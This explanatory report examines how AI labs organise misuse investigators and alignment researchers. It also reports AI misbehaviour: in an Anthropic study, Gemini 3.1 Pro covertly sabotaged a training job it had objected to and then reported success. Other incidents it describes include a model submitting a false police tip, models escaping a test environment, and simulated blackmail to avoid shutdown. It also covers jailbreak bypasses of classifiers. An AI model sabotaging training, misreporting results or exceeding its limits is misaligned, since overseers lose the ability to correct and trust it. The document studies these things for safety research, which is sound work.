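# Separating AI misuse-response teams from alignment research staff

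## What do misuse-response teams and alignment researchers each do?

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ both misuse-response teams and alignment researchers to keep those models safe. Misuse-response teams find and stop people who are abusing the models. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems behave as intended, including systems more capable than today's. Misuse work arrives in bursts. When there is too much for the response team to handle, managers may borrow alignment researchers, which delays research that has no deadline. Keeping the groups apart is one way to prevent this, but each group learns things the other could use, and separation makes those harder to share.

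### Two kinds of harm

*Misuse* is harm that a person causes with an AI model, such as fraud, hacking or propaganda. *Misalignment* is a model acting against the intentions of its developers or users without anyone asking it to. Google DeepMind made much the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. Its researchers grouped risks by the countermeasures that work on them. Against misuse, they test whether a model can cause harm and, if it can, add security measures and limit its deployment. Against misalignment, they start with oversight, meaning ways for people to check what a model is doing. They gave less attention to plain mistakes, which ordinary testing can reduce drastically because there is no adversary, and to structural risks, which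 often each need a separate remedy.

In October 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to originate in Iran. The reporter Daryna Antoniuk wrote in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the users had invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and placed nearly 100 of them with roughly a dozen outlets. This was a clear case of misuse, because ChatGPT did what its users asked and the harm came from their purpose.

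A false police tip from July 2026 is an example of misalignment. Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The tip ended up in the spam records and never reached an investigator.

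This example is mild and arguably borderline. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content for a sample task and was not trying to mislead anyone, in which case Google DeepMind's researchers might classify it as a mistake. It still counts as misalignment in the broad sense above, because nobody asked for a false tip and Anthropic didn't want one. Alignment researchers study questions like whether a model made a mistake or acted knowingly.

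### A misuse case, step by step

A misuse-response team consists of the trust-and-safety, threat-intelligence and enforcement staff who detect, investigate and stop misuse. Threat intelligence means investigating who is abusing a system, how and why. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page about its investigators lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's investigators may divide the job differently, but a Russian campaign they exposed alongside the Iranian one fits the list well enough to illustrate each step. They named it "Dark Clark" and described it in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026.

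Much detection is automatic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, during conversations. Because each message in a propaganda campaign can look innocent, Anthropic also uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries for a whole account. Its investigators also look for odd spikes in activity and monitor hacker forums and social media. Location alone catches few people. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Dark Clark operators used VPNs, which disguise where a user is.

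The Russian operators used ChatGPT chiefly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), so OpenAI could read how they described their own campaign. The reports described the Social Research Center, a self-styled research platform with employees in Latin America. They also discussed wage scales, hiring and firing, from which OpenAI's investigators inferred that the Russians probably controlled the center rather than just watching it or working for it, as CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The local employees apparently did not know about the Russian involvement.

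These operators exaggerated to their bosses, though, and took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the investigators had to check their claims against outside evidence. In one report, the operators wrote that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press supported that claim, as did a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the campaign's reach at 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, the first 5 among the operations it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operators' articles got a 4, and their social media comments, which hardly anyone read, got a 2.

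OpenAI did not name the organisation behind either the Russian or the Iranian accounts. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI noted this pattern but declined to attribute the campaign to Politology or to any government agency. For the Iranian accounts, the investigators concluded that the culprit was a commercial company running campaigns for hire, but could not tell which one.

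OpenAI then banned the accounts, but a ban only cuts off access to the model. When NPR published its story, the posts by one of the invented journalists were still up in the community section of Daily Kos, a US news site.

The fifth step, strengthening, connects an investigation to the rest of the company. At Anthropic, investigators' findings inform classifiers, usage policies and other safeguards, the measures around a model that prevent or detect harmful use. The wider Safeguards team can also take a problem to the model's fine-tuning staff, who can change the reward models that score its answers during training. In the last step, sharing, OpenAI passed information on both campaigns to the relevant authorities and published its findings.

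Most of this work is investigative, and the people who do it have backgrounds in investigation. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and later ran threat intelligence at Meta, according to his speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). Skill at training neural networks would not have helped much in an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Investigators sampled 36 articles on the website of a supposed expert institute and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. They also noticed a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in several Slavic languages, and Germans call that coalition the traffic-light coalition, so the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic original.

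### Alignment research runs on a different clock

Anthropic's alignment team is responsible for understanding the risks of AI models and finding ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Its researchers build training methods and datasets and test how models behave in a wide range of circumstances.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is an example of such work. In 2025, Anthropic had reported simulations in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown, and the 2026 project looked for further failures of this kind. The researchers imagined situations in which a failure would do harm and wrote them up as simulated workplaces. They then had an automated auditor run models through these simulations and read the transcripts by hand, with no guarantee that such a search would find anything.

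It found covert interference in one scenario, in which the team on a fictional alignment project at an AI company is about to run a training job that strips out a model's internal representations of introspection. The model under test, working as the project's research agent, has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the file that specified what to remove with zeros, so that the job removed nothing, and then reported a successful run. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered covertly in a total of 200 runs.

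Twenty runs per model is a small sample, so these rates are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 20 is roughly 34% to 74%, and even a model with 0 out of 20 could have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues had also tuned the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found a version that would trigger the behaviour in that model. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a remark that the situation might be a test. Covert sabotage was slightly more common in those runs (7 of 12, against 4 of 8), but this is far too little data to settle whether the suspicion was related to the behaviour.

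The researchers produced case studies and a list of reasons for caution, while OpenAI's investigators produced a set of banned accounts. No attacker was active while the researchers worked, and a month's delay would have caused no visible harm. This makes alignment research easy to postpone, most of all long-term research, which nobody expects to improve a deployed model within about 18 months.

The two groups' work differs in degree, since alignment researchers also investigate incidents. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and found that Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway.

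### Why the response team's workload is uneven

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, an average of about one a month. In the six weeks from August 25 to October 8, 2026, it published the case of the fake institute, the Russian and Iranian campaigns, and a case unrelated to propaganda. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from OpenAI, describes this last case, an attempt to extract ChatGPT's protected reasoning (the internal record of how a model works through a task), apparently to help train a competing model. The attempt involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack* (2026).

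Publication dates don't reliably show when the work happened, since the extraction attempts went back to early July and the Iranian articles to July 2025. If anything, this makes planning seem harder, because very different cases can overlap.

A manager also can't tell at the outset how big a case will be. The inquiry into the fake institute began with some AI-generated social media posts. Outside events matter too. The Iranian network posted more after the US-Iran war began, according to the summary accompanying The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A developer that hires enough investigators for an average month can fall behind in a bad one, but hiring enough for a bad month can leave some with too little to do the rest of the time. A *surge* is a period in which incidents create more work than the response team can do.

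### Why managers turn to alignment researchers

If a company has staffed its misuse-response team for an average month, alignment researchers are an obvious source of help during a surge. They know machine learning, which the response team needs. Anthropic describes the research needed to design its enforcement systems as a considerable challenge, because its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) while adding little computation and leaving harmless conversations alone. Alignment researchers also already work with the company's models, sometimes including unreleased ones, so nobody has to arrange access. Reassigning them is easier to justify than taking engineers off a product and having to explain the delay, because a safety researcher who moves to a safety emergency is, on paper, still doing the same job.

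An alignment researcher on loan to a misuse-response team can build a classifier or work out how someone got a model to reveal protected reasoning, but would be a novice at tracing who pays the staff of a think tank in Latin America. How much a surge in misuse work draws staff away from research therefore depends on the kind of work involved.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that began in April. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work on safeguards and security. This shows that a developer will interrupt research for urgent defensive work, but it is weaker evidence about alignment research in particular. The trigger was the company's growing exposure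 to attack, and Anthropic did not mention a wave of misuse or name alignment researchers among those it moved. The idea that they would be moved next is an inference from their skills and position.

### Three kinds of separation

A company that wants to protect its researchers can separate the two groups in more than one way. For example, a campaign like Dark Clark might surface while an alignment researcher is halfway through a year of simulations. If the groups have separate *reporting lines*, the head of the response team needs someone more senior to agree before assigning the researcher to the case. If the *staff* are separate, a rule or a budget keeps the researcher on the simulations no matter who asks. If the *information* is separate, the researcher never sees the case, including what the operators typed and what the classifiers missed.

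Any of these can exist without the others. Two groups can have a firm rule against borrowing each other's staff and still share a manager and read the same files. Groups under different executives can lend each other people every month.

A response team's files may matter a good deal to alignment researchers because they include records of real fraudsters. Lynch and colleagues had to invent one for a simulation in which a company founder tries to get an AI agent to help hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs the model assisted the fraud, and in others it defied the founder by secretly warning the investors.

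Separating staff may protect long-term research, but it may also hold back information, because people carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. A rule against borrowing staff may also fail when incidents surge if the same executive runs both groups and can waive it. The question is whether separating staff or separating information protects long-term research during a surge, and which of them deprives the two groups of knowledge they need.

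## How do AI developers arrange the two groups?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep misuse investigators and alignment researchers in different groups, but some separate them more than others. OpenAI's threat investigators belong to its Security organisation, while its safety teams report to an executive who also oversees research. Anthropic has a research team that studies both misuse and misalignment and works closely with the staff who run its safeguards. Google's investigators and alignment researchers work in separate parts of a much larger company.

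Most of the public evidence is about reporting lines. Companies announce who will run a team, and reporters learn who has left. Rules about lending a researcher to the other group for a month, or about which case files a researcher may open, rarely become public. An organisation chart therefore isn't enough to establish whether a company keeps the two groups' staff or information separate.

### OpenAI's three safety teams of 2023

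OpenAI once had a trust-and-safety team to stop its models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. Woo and Palazzolo (2024), in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*, reported that in the weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, the company appeared to have quietly given up a months-long search for Willner's successor. OpenAI replaced the team with three others called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), a copy of a post from The Verge.

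OpenAI's Safety Systems team dealt with models already in use. Its tasks included protecting users' privacy and keeping language models from giving false information, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Preparedness assessed new models for dangerous abilities and scored each one after training and again after developers had tried to reduce the risks.

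On paper, this nearly separated urgent work from long-term research. Safety Systems would have handled a wave of abuse on ChatGPT, while Superalignment had its own leaders, its own agenda and a pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. There is little reason to think OpenAI drew the lines for that purpose, though. Woo and Palazzolo linked the overhaul to growing worry about disinformation before elections, which is a reason to take misuse seriously but not a reason to shield researchers from it. "Replaced" is also an imprecise word, because Superalignment did a kind of research that the old trust-and-safety division had never done. Most of the division's daily work must have gone to Safety Systems or to staff outside the three teams.

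### How the long-term teams ended

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after starting it. Sutskever and Leike left that week. The company planned to integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had put too little computing power into learning how to control AI much smarter than people. In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

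Other researchers working on the safety of future systems also left OpenAI that year, according to a former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, cited in Fortune (2024). The company later disbanded two more teams focused on long-term work, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, according to Calcalist.

Research can continue after the team doing it is disbanded. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees safety and security at the company, testified that other teams were doing some of the research previously done by the disbanded Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. His testimony was reported in thevergetoday's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a copy of one of The Verge's updates from the trial. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, whose testimony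 suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Each witness either worked with one side of the dispute or was called by it. Neither account includes a count of the projects that survived, so "some" could mean most of the research or very little.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team even though the team had a separate identity, prominent leaders and a public promise of resources, so a team's name and budget do not guarantee its survival. Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products and a shortage of computing power, rather than misuse work. A rule against lending researchers to a misuse-response team would not have fixed either problem.

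### OpenAI's investigators belong to Security

According to OpenAI's job listing *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, the Threat Intelligence team is part of the company's Security organisation. The team protects OpenAI's technology, staff and research from attackers, and it also finds people who misuse the models. The same investigators may therefore have to handle an attempt to break into OpenAI and a customer using ChatGPT to plan a break-in elsewhere at the same time, and too much of either kind of work can overload them.

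Applicants need strong scripting skills and experience in threat intelligence, incident response, offensive security or a similar field. OpenAI does not ask them for experience in training neural networks, so the investigators probably need help when a case calls for a better classifier. The listing says they work with Safety Systems, Product Policy and Integrity to turn their findings into better detection, enforcement and safety measures. A surge would probably reach safety researchers as a request from Threat Intelligence to Safety Systems, without anyone formally moving to Security.

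Threat Intelligence may not be OpenAI's only group of investigators. Kolter's list of safety groups included "other teams focusing on investigations", alongside Safety Systems, Preparedness, an alignment team and a model policy team. Either Kolter counted Threat Intelligence as a safety group even though it is part of Security, or OpenAI has other investigators elsewhere. The job listing is for someone who will mostly study hackers, so the people who traced the Dark Clark propaganda campaign may not have the same managers.

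The company also divides its incident plans, but in a different way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. Of the four kinds of severe risk it covers, three mostly involve misuse: hacking, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which includes a model evading the people who are supposed to direct it. So misuse and misalignment fall under the same safety plan. After someone spots a possible incident, for example through automated monitoring or a user's complaint, staff judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams. "Response teams" investigate and contain it. OpenAI does not specify in the framework who belongs to these teams or whether they can call on researchers.

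OpenAI does explain there why propaganda cases mostly arrive after a model's release. It thinks monitoring a model in use is often a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand. If so, better tests before launch won't much reduce this part of the investigators' workload.

At least one body is responsible for both Security and the safety teams. According to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, its board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, oversees safety and security practices across the whole company. Paul Christiano, the founder of a nonprofit alignment research organisation, is joining the committee. A board committee can ask why long-term research has stalled, but it is badly placed to rule on a request to borrow two researchers for three weeks, so that decision would fall to executives.

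### The merger of safety and research in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The head of Safety Systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over in the interim. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Wired that safety work needed to be integrated with the development of new models and to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

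This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Heidecke's job had already covered the alignment of models, reward systems based on written rules, and Preparedness's tests for dangerous abilities. The 2026 change therefore took a group that already handled both alignment and misuse prevention under one manager and moved it closer to the people who build models.

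The merger probably did little to change how separate alignment researchers are from threat investigators, since the reports describe a change to the safety teams and the investigators belong to Security. If the head of Security wanted to borrow an alignment researcher, Glaese would presumably have to agree, or someone senior to both would have to insist. This barrier is real but low, because Glaese could agree every time.

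The merger may also interrupt long-term research in a different way. Chen wanted safety staff to have more influence on launches, and a researcher who helps decide whether a model is ready may have to spend the weeks before its release checking it. Alignment researchers' long-term projects could then stall even if OpenAI never assigned them misuse cases. On the other hand, an executive who runs both research and safety can move people from building models to making them safe. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety, though it is unclear whether the merger made this easier.

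### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, a few weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had divided responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking among senior staff in existing teams.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and wrote that, as it understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

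The Financial Times report and OpenAI's account are both compatible with a group of specialists who used to have their own head and now answer separately to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out in an update that OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now had responsibility for separate areas. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point. Whether the specialists still count as a team depends on how they work, for example whether they plan together and whether anyone compares the risk from hacking with the risk from biology before a launch.

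The change in reporting lines was modest. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the head of Preparedness post was already inside Safety Systems when OpenAI advertised it in December 2025, so the specialists had been part of the organisation that Jain now runs, with one more manager between them and its head. Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

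The lack of a head of Preparedness can still matter when misuse surges. Preparedness specialists study how misuse could develop, so their skills are useful to a response team struggling with current cases. Suppose hacking cases double in a month and the response team asks for the people who test models' hacking abilities. A head of Preparedness could have objected that the next model's tests would suffer. Without one, the cybersecurity lead has to make that case alone, or Jain has to think of it. This is an inference from the structure, and no public report describes such a request.

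TNW also gave an argument for the new arrangement. Staff in a central risk team work far from the engineers who could fix the problems, so they can end up writing warnings that nobody acts on. Spreading them out puts them next to those engineers, but then no single team has the whole picture, or clear ownership of the decision that a model has become too dangerous to release. OpenAI itself reportedly described the changes as streamlining before it sells shares to the public, after Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests". Engadget referred to staff cuts, but TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

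### A dispute about sharing information

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said publicly that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, which the company denied. OpenAI told Korbak the reason for his firing was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

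OpenAI has not given enough detail for an outsider to judge who is right. The case concerned information that left the company, so it is not evidence that OpenAI restricts information between its own teams, but it could affect them indirectly. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may share with an approved outside investigator may also become more careful about what they tell colleagues in another department, even if no manager decided that they should.

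### Anthropic's researchers between the groups

Anthropic has taken a different approach, with a permanent research team close to its response staff. In 2025 it introduced the Safeguards Research Team, which had ten members, including its lead at the time, Mrinank Sharma. The announcement followed the company's release of Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on written rules about what a model may help with. The team planned to study *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), automate *red teaming* (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), and develop ways to monitor models for both misuse and misalignment.

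The last task is why one team can serve both groups. A monitor that reads a model's output and flags a fraudster's request has much in common with one that flags a model deceiving its user. Both raise some of the same research problems, such as how to catch rare events without raising thousands of false alarms.

The team works closely with the wider Safeguards organisation, which builds the infrastructure for deploying models safely, puts protections in place and maintains the rules for users. Anthropic said this contact with operations would help researchers understand the threats they were defending against, notice early signs of misalignment and choose urgent problems. They would also find out quickly whether their solutions worked and gain experience of running them in a real product.

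These are mainly reasons to share information. Without it, a researcher may spend six months designing a monitor against an attack that nobody uses, when a colleague in operations could have told them so in a few minutes. But choosing "pressing challenges" also encourages the team to work on whatever is urgent, and its announcement did not limit how much of its time operations could take.

This arrangement's main advantage during a surge is that the response staff already have researchers to turn to. Ten people who know the systems can help on the first day while their alignment colleagues continue running simulations. But these ten are also the obvious people to interrupt, so their research on monitoring misaligned models may suffer first. Ten people also can't take on much extra work, and in 2026 Anthropic still moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards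 and security.

Anthropic's threat investigators overlap with the research team too. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, leads a team that investigates real misuse and looks for new ways to get around the company's safeguards, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography. He previously built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked on threat intelligence at Google. Investigators with that background may attack a safeguard by copying what criminals do, while machine-learning researchers may automate thousands of attempts. If both groups test the same safeguards, each has a reason to read the other's results.

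The announcement of the Safeguards Research Team is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted from the team, but much weaker evidence of who can reassign its members today. This is because the announcement did not name the executive above the team, and the team's membership may have changed a great deal since 2025.

### Google and xAI

Google keeps the two kinds of work furthest apart. The Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks criminals and state-backed hackers across the company's products and its customers' systems, so abuse of the Gemini models is only part of its work. Alignment researchers work at Google DeepMind. But in 2025 the threat group described how findings about the abuse of Gemini had helped DeepMind strengthen its classifiers and the model itself. DeepMind's safety researchers also work on misuse, as their paper on AGI safety shows, so Google's split between investigators and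 researchers is not a split between misuse and misalignment.

A large threat intelligence group can respond to a surge by moving investigators from other cases before anyone asks DeepMind for help, but it can't replace machine-learning expertise this way.

xAI had two or three people working full-time on safety in early 2026, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of a Bloomberg column. If that is correct, separating misuse response from alignment research would leave only one or two people in each group.

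| Company | Misuse investigators | Alignment researchers | Known links between them | Stated reason for the links or mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threat Intelligence, within Security | Safety teams under Mia Glaese, who also oversees research | Investigators work with Safety Systems, Product Policy and Integrity | Give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models and launches |
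| Anthropic | Threat Intelligence, which works with Safeguards | An alignment team | The Safeguards Research Team studies both misuse and misalignment | Understand threats better, get faster feedback and gain experience with real products |
| Google | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Google DeepMind | DeepMind uses findings about the abuse of Gemini | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued publicly for bringing safety staff closer to other work, OpenAI to give them more influence over launches and Anthropic to improve research on safeguards. Neither mentioned protecting researchers from emergencies. Investigators and alignment researchers may still work apart simply because their skills differ. That separation might work well, but managers would have little reason to defend it when incidents surge, because they didn't create it to protect anything.

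### How many people work on safety?

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. That number covers more than alignment research, because the groups Kolter listed ranged from guardrails and model policy to investigations. It is therefore closer to the combined size of the misuse-response and alignment groups than to the size of either.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary. By this rough estimate, safety staff make up about 3.4% of employees. Subtracting 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

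The estimate depends on how it defines safety work, which is unclear. An engineer who builds fraud classifiers might count at one company and not at another, and Google's threat investigators would not appear in a count of DeepMind's staff. Olson's figure for OpenAI matches Kolter's, but both could have originated with OpenAI, so the match is weak confirmation.

A surge in misuse work could quickly reduce alignment research. If 50 of OpenAI's 200 safety staff did long-term alignment research (the 50 is hypothetical), lending ten of them to a response team for two months would cut that research capacity by a fifth, not counting the time they would need to pick up their projects again.

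## What has diverted safety researchers to urgent work?

The best-documented changes in safety researchers' priorities had causes other than lending staff to a misuse-response team, which is the simplest way for urgent work to interrupt long-term research. At Anthropic, a published safety commitment led researchers to build defences against jailbreaks, and the interpretability team later helped investigate models that had misbehaved. At Google DeepMind, a team gave up an ambitious research agenda largely because its members were disappointed with the results. Misuse incidents may also have pulled alignment researchers away, but there is no clear public example.

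How to protect the research depends on why staff were diverted from it. A rule against borrowing staff can stop a manager from reassigning someone during a surge, but not a team from deciding that its old project was a mistake.

### A promise about jailbreaks

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The early versions relied on if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of capability. The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's models had to resist jailbreaks on these subjects.

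Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The urgency came from a threshold the company had set for itself rather than from an attack.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on the company's own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that researchers had prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Anthropic (2026) similarly said, when it announced the policy's third version, that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3.

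Research was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle customers' complaints about false alarms, decide who deserved an exemption and make sure partner companies offering Anthropic's models used the same protections. Many of these people had different managers and other priorities, so a Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with their departments. Separate reporting lines give little protection against this kind of demand, because the purpose of the commitment was to get people to cooperate across them.

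Karnofsky counted the jailbreak defences as a partial success but was "pretty uncertain" whether they had been worth the energy they took. In a footnote, he conceded that the researchers might have done something better with their time. He still thought the classifiers were a pretty good choice, since the project was relatively quick and he tends to favour work with tangibly useful results. He did not say what the researchers would have done otherwise, so it is unclear how much long-term alignment research, if any, Anthropic gave up.

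Karnofsky also warned more generally that if a safety policy demands a lot of work for a modest benefit, much of that work falls to the employees who care most about safety, and may divert them from what should be their top priorities. He was describing a risk and did not say how many people were affected, though he did write that the old policy had been distorting Anthropic's safety work daily. He led the policy's rewrite, so he had a reason to dwell on the old version's faults. His doubts about the jailbreak work are more persuasive than his general complaints, because there he was questioning one of the policy's achievements.

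The policy created less urgency around the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5. Anthropic's staff understood these levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky considered implausible on the expected timescale without pausing AI development or something close to it. Staff could either gamble on drastic measures or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. A commitment therefore seems most likely to pull researchers off other projects when its target is difficult but achievable.

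### Was the effort worth it?

Several people who replied to Karnofsky's post doubted that the work had succeeded. One critic, called Oli by another commenter, thought anyone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. He admitted he had spent only about five hours on the question. Another commenter pointed out that his main example was about sarin, a chemical weapon, and that Anthropic had excluded chemical weapons from the relevant claim in a footnote.

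One of the people behind the sarin example then said their group had later found a way past the filters for biological weapons too, which took about 40 person-hours. They reported it, and it has since been patched. Someone else noted that an attacker who needs many attempts to find a jailbreak gives the company many chances to detect the attack. One successful attack doesn't show how long a typical one takes, but 40 hours of expert work is an obstacle for the amateurs ASL-3 was mostly concerned with, and a much smaller one for a well-funded group.

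The same critic argued that if-then commitments had diverted the whole field. Somebody has to test whether a model has crossed a threshold, and testing organisations such as METR and Apollo became the most prestigious places to work in AI safety. He thought no other decision had affected the allocation of talent as much. One commenter rejected significant parts of the argument but conceded that the critic's view of these policies had held up better than their own. Another argued that METR's work is valuable regardless of company commitments, because the world needs an independent organisation that can keep assessing how dangerous current AI systems are.

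This dispute supports the idea that commitments influence where safety researchers work. It is poor evidence that commitments drew people away from long-term alignment research, because the critic mostly wanted people to campaign for direct limits on AI development instead.

### Commitments since the rewrite

The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not meet its safety requirements. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of public goals, which it grades itself on and may change. Karnofsky expected embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide enough pressure to meet the goals. While drafting them, staff asked themselves whether they might later wish they had spent the resources on something else, which a manager should also ask before moving researchers to urgent work.

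Some goals still direct research towards misuse. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its staff were only moderately confident of succeeding because this was a research problem. They finished in October, nearly three months early. Their automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with eight questions about biological weapons, and it matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. A project like this takes researchers' time at first but may save it later if the response team can run the system without them.

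Anthropic's roadmap also includes an unusually clear case of near-term work delaying long-term work, although it concerns security. The company had planned two "moonshot" projects, including a prototype of how it would work under extreme security. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 to free resources for fixing many smaller weaknesses, which it judged would do more for safety. By October 19 Anthropic considered both moonshots broadly achieved, though it had not focused on the physical security controls. The public deadline may have helped the long-term work resume, since Anthropic had to explain the postponement and set a new date.

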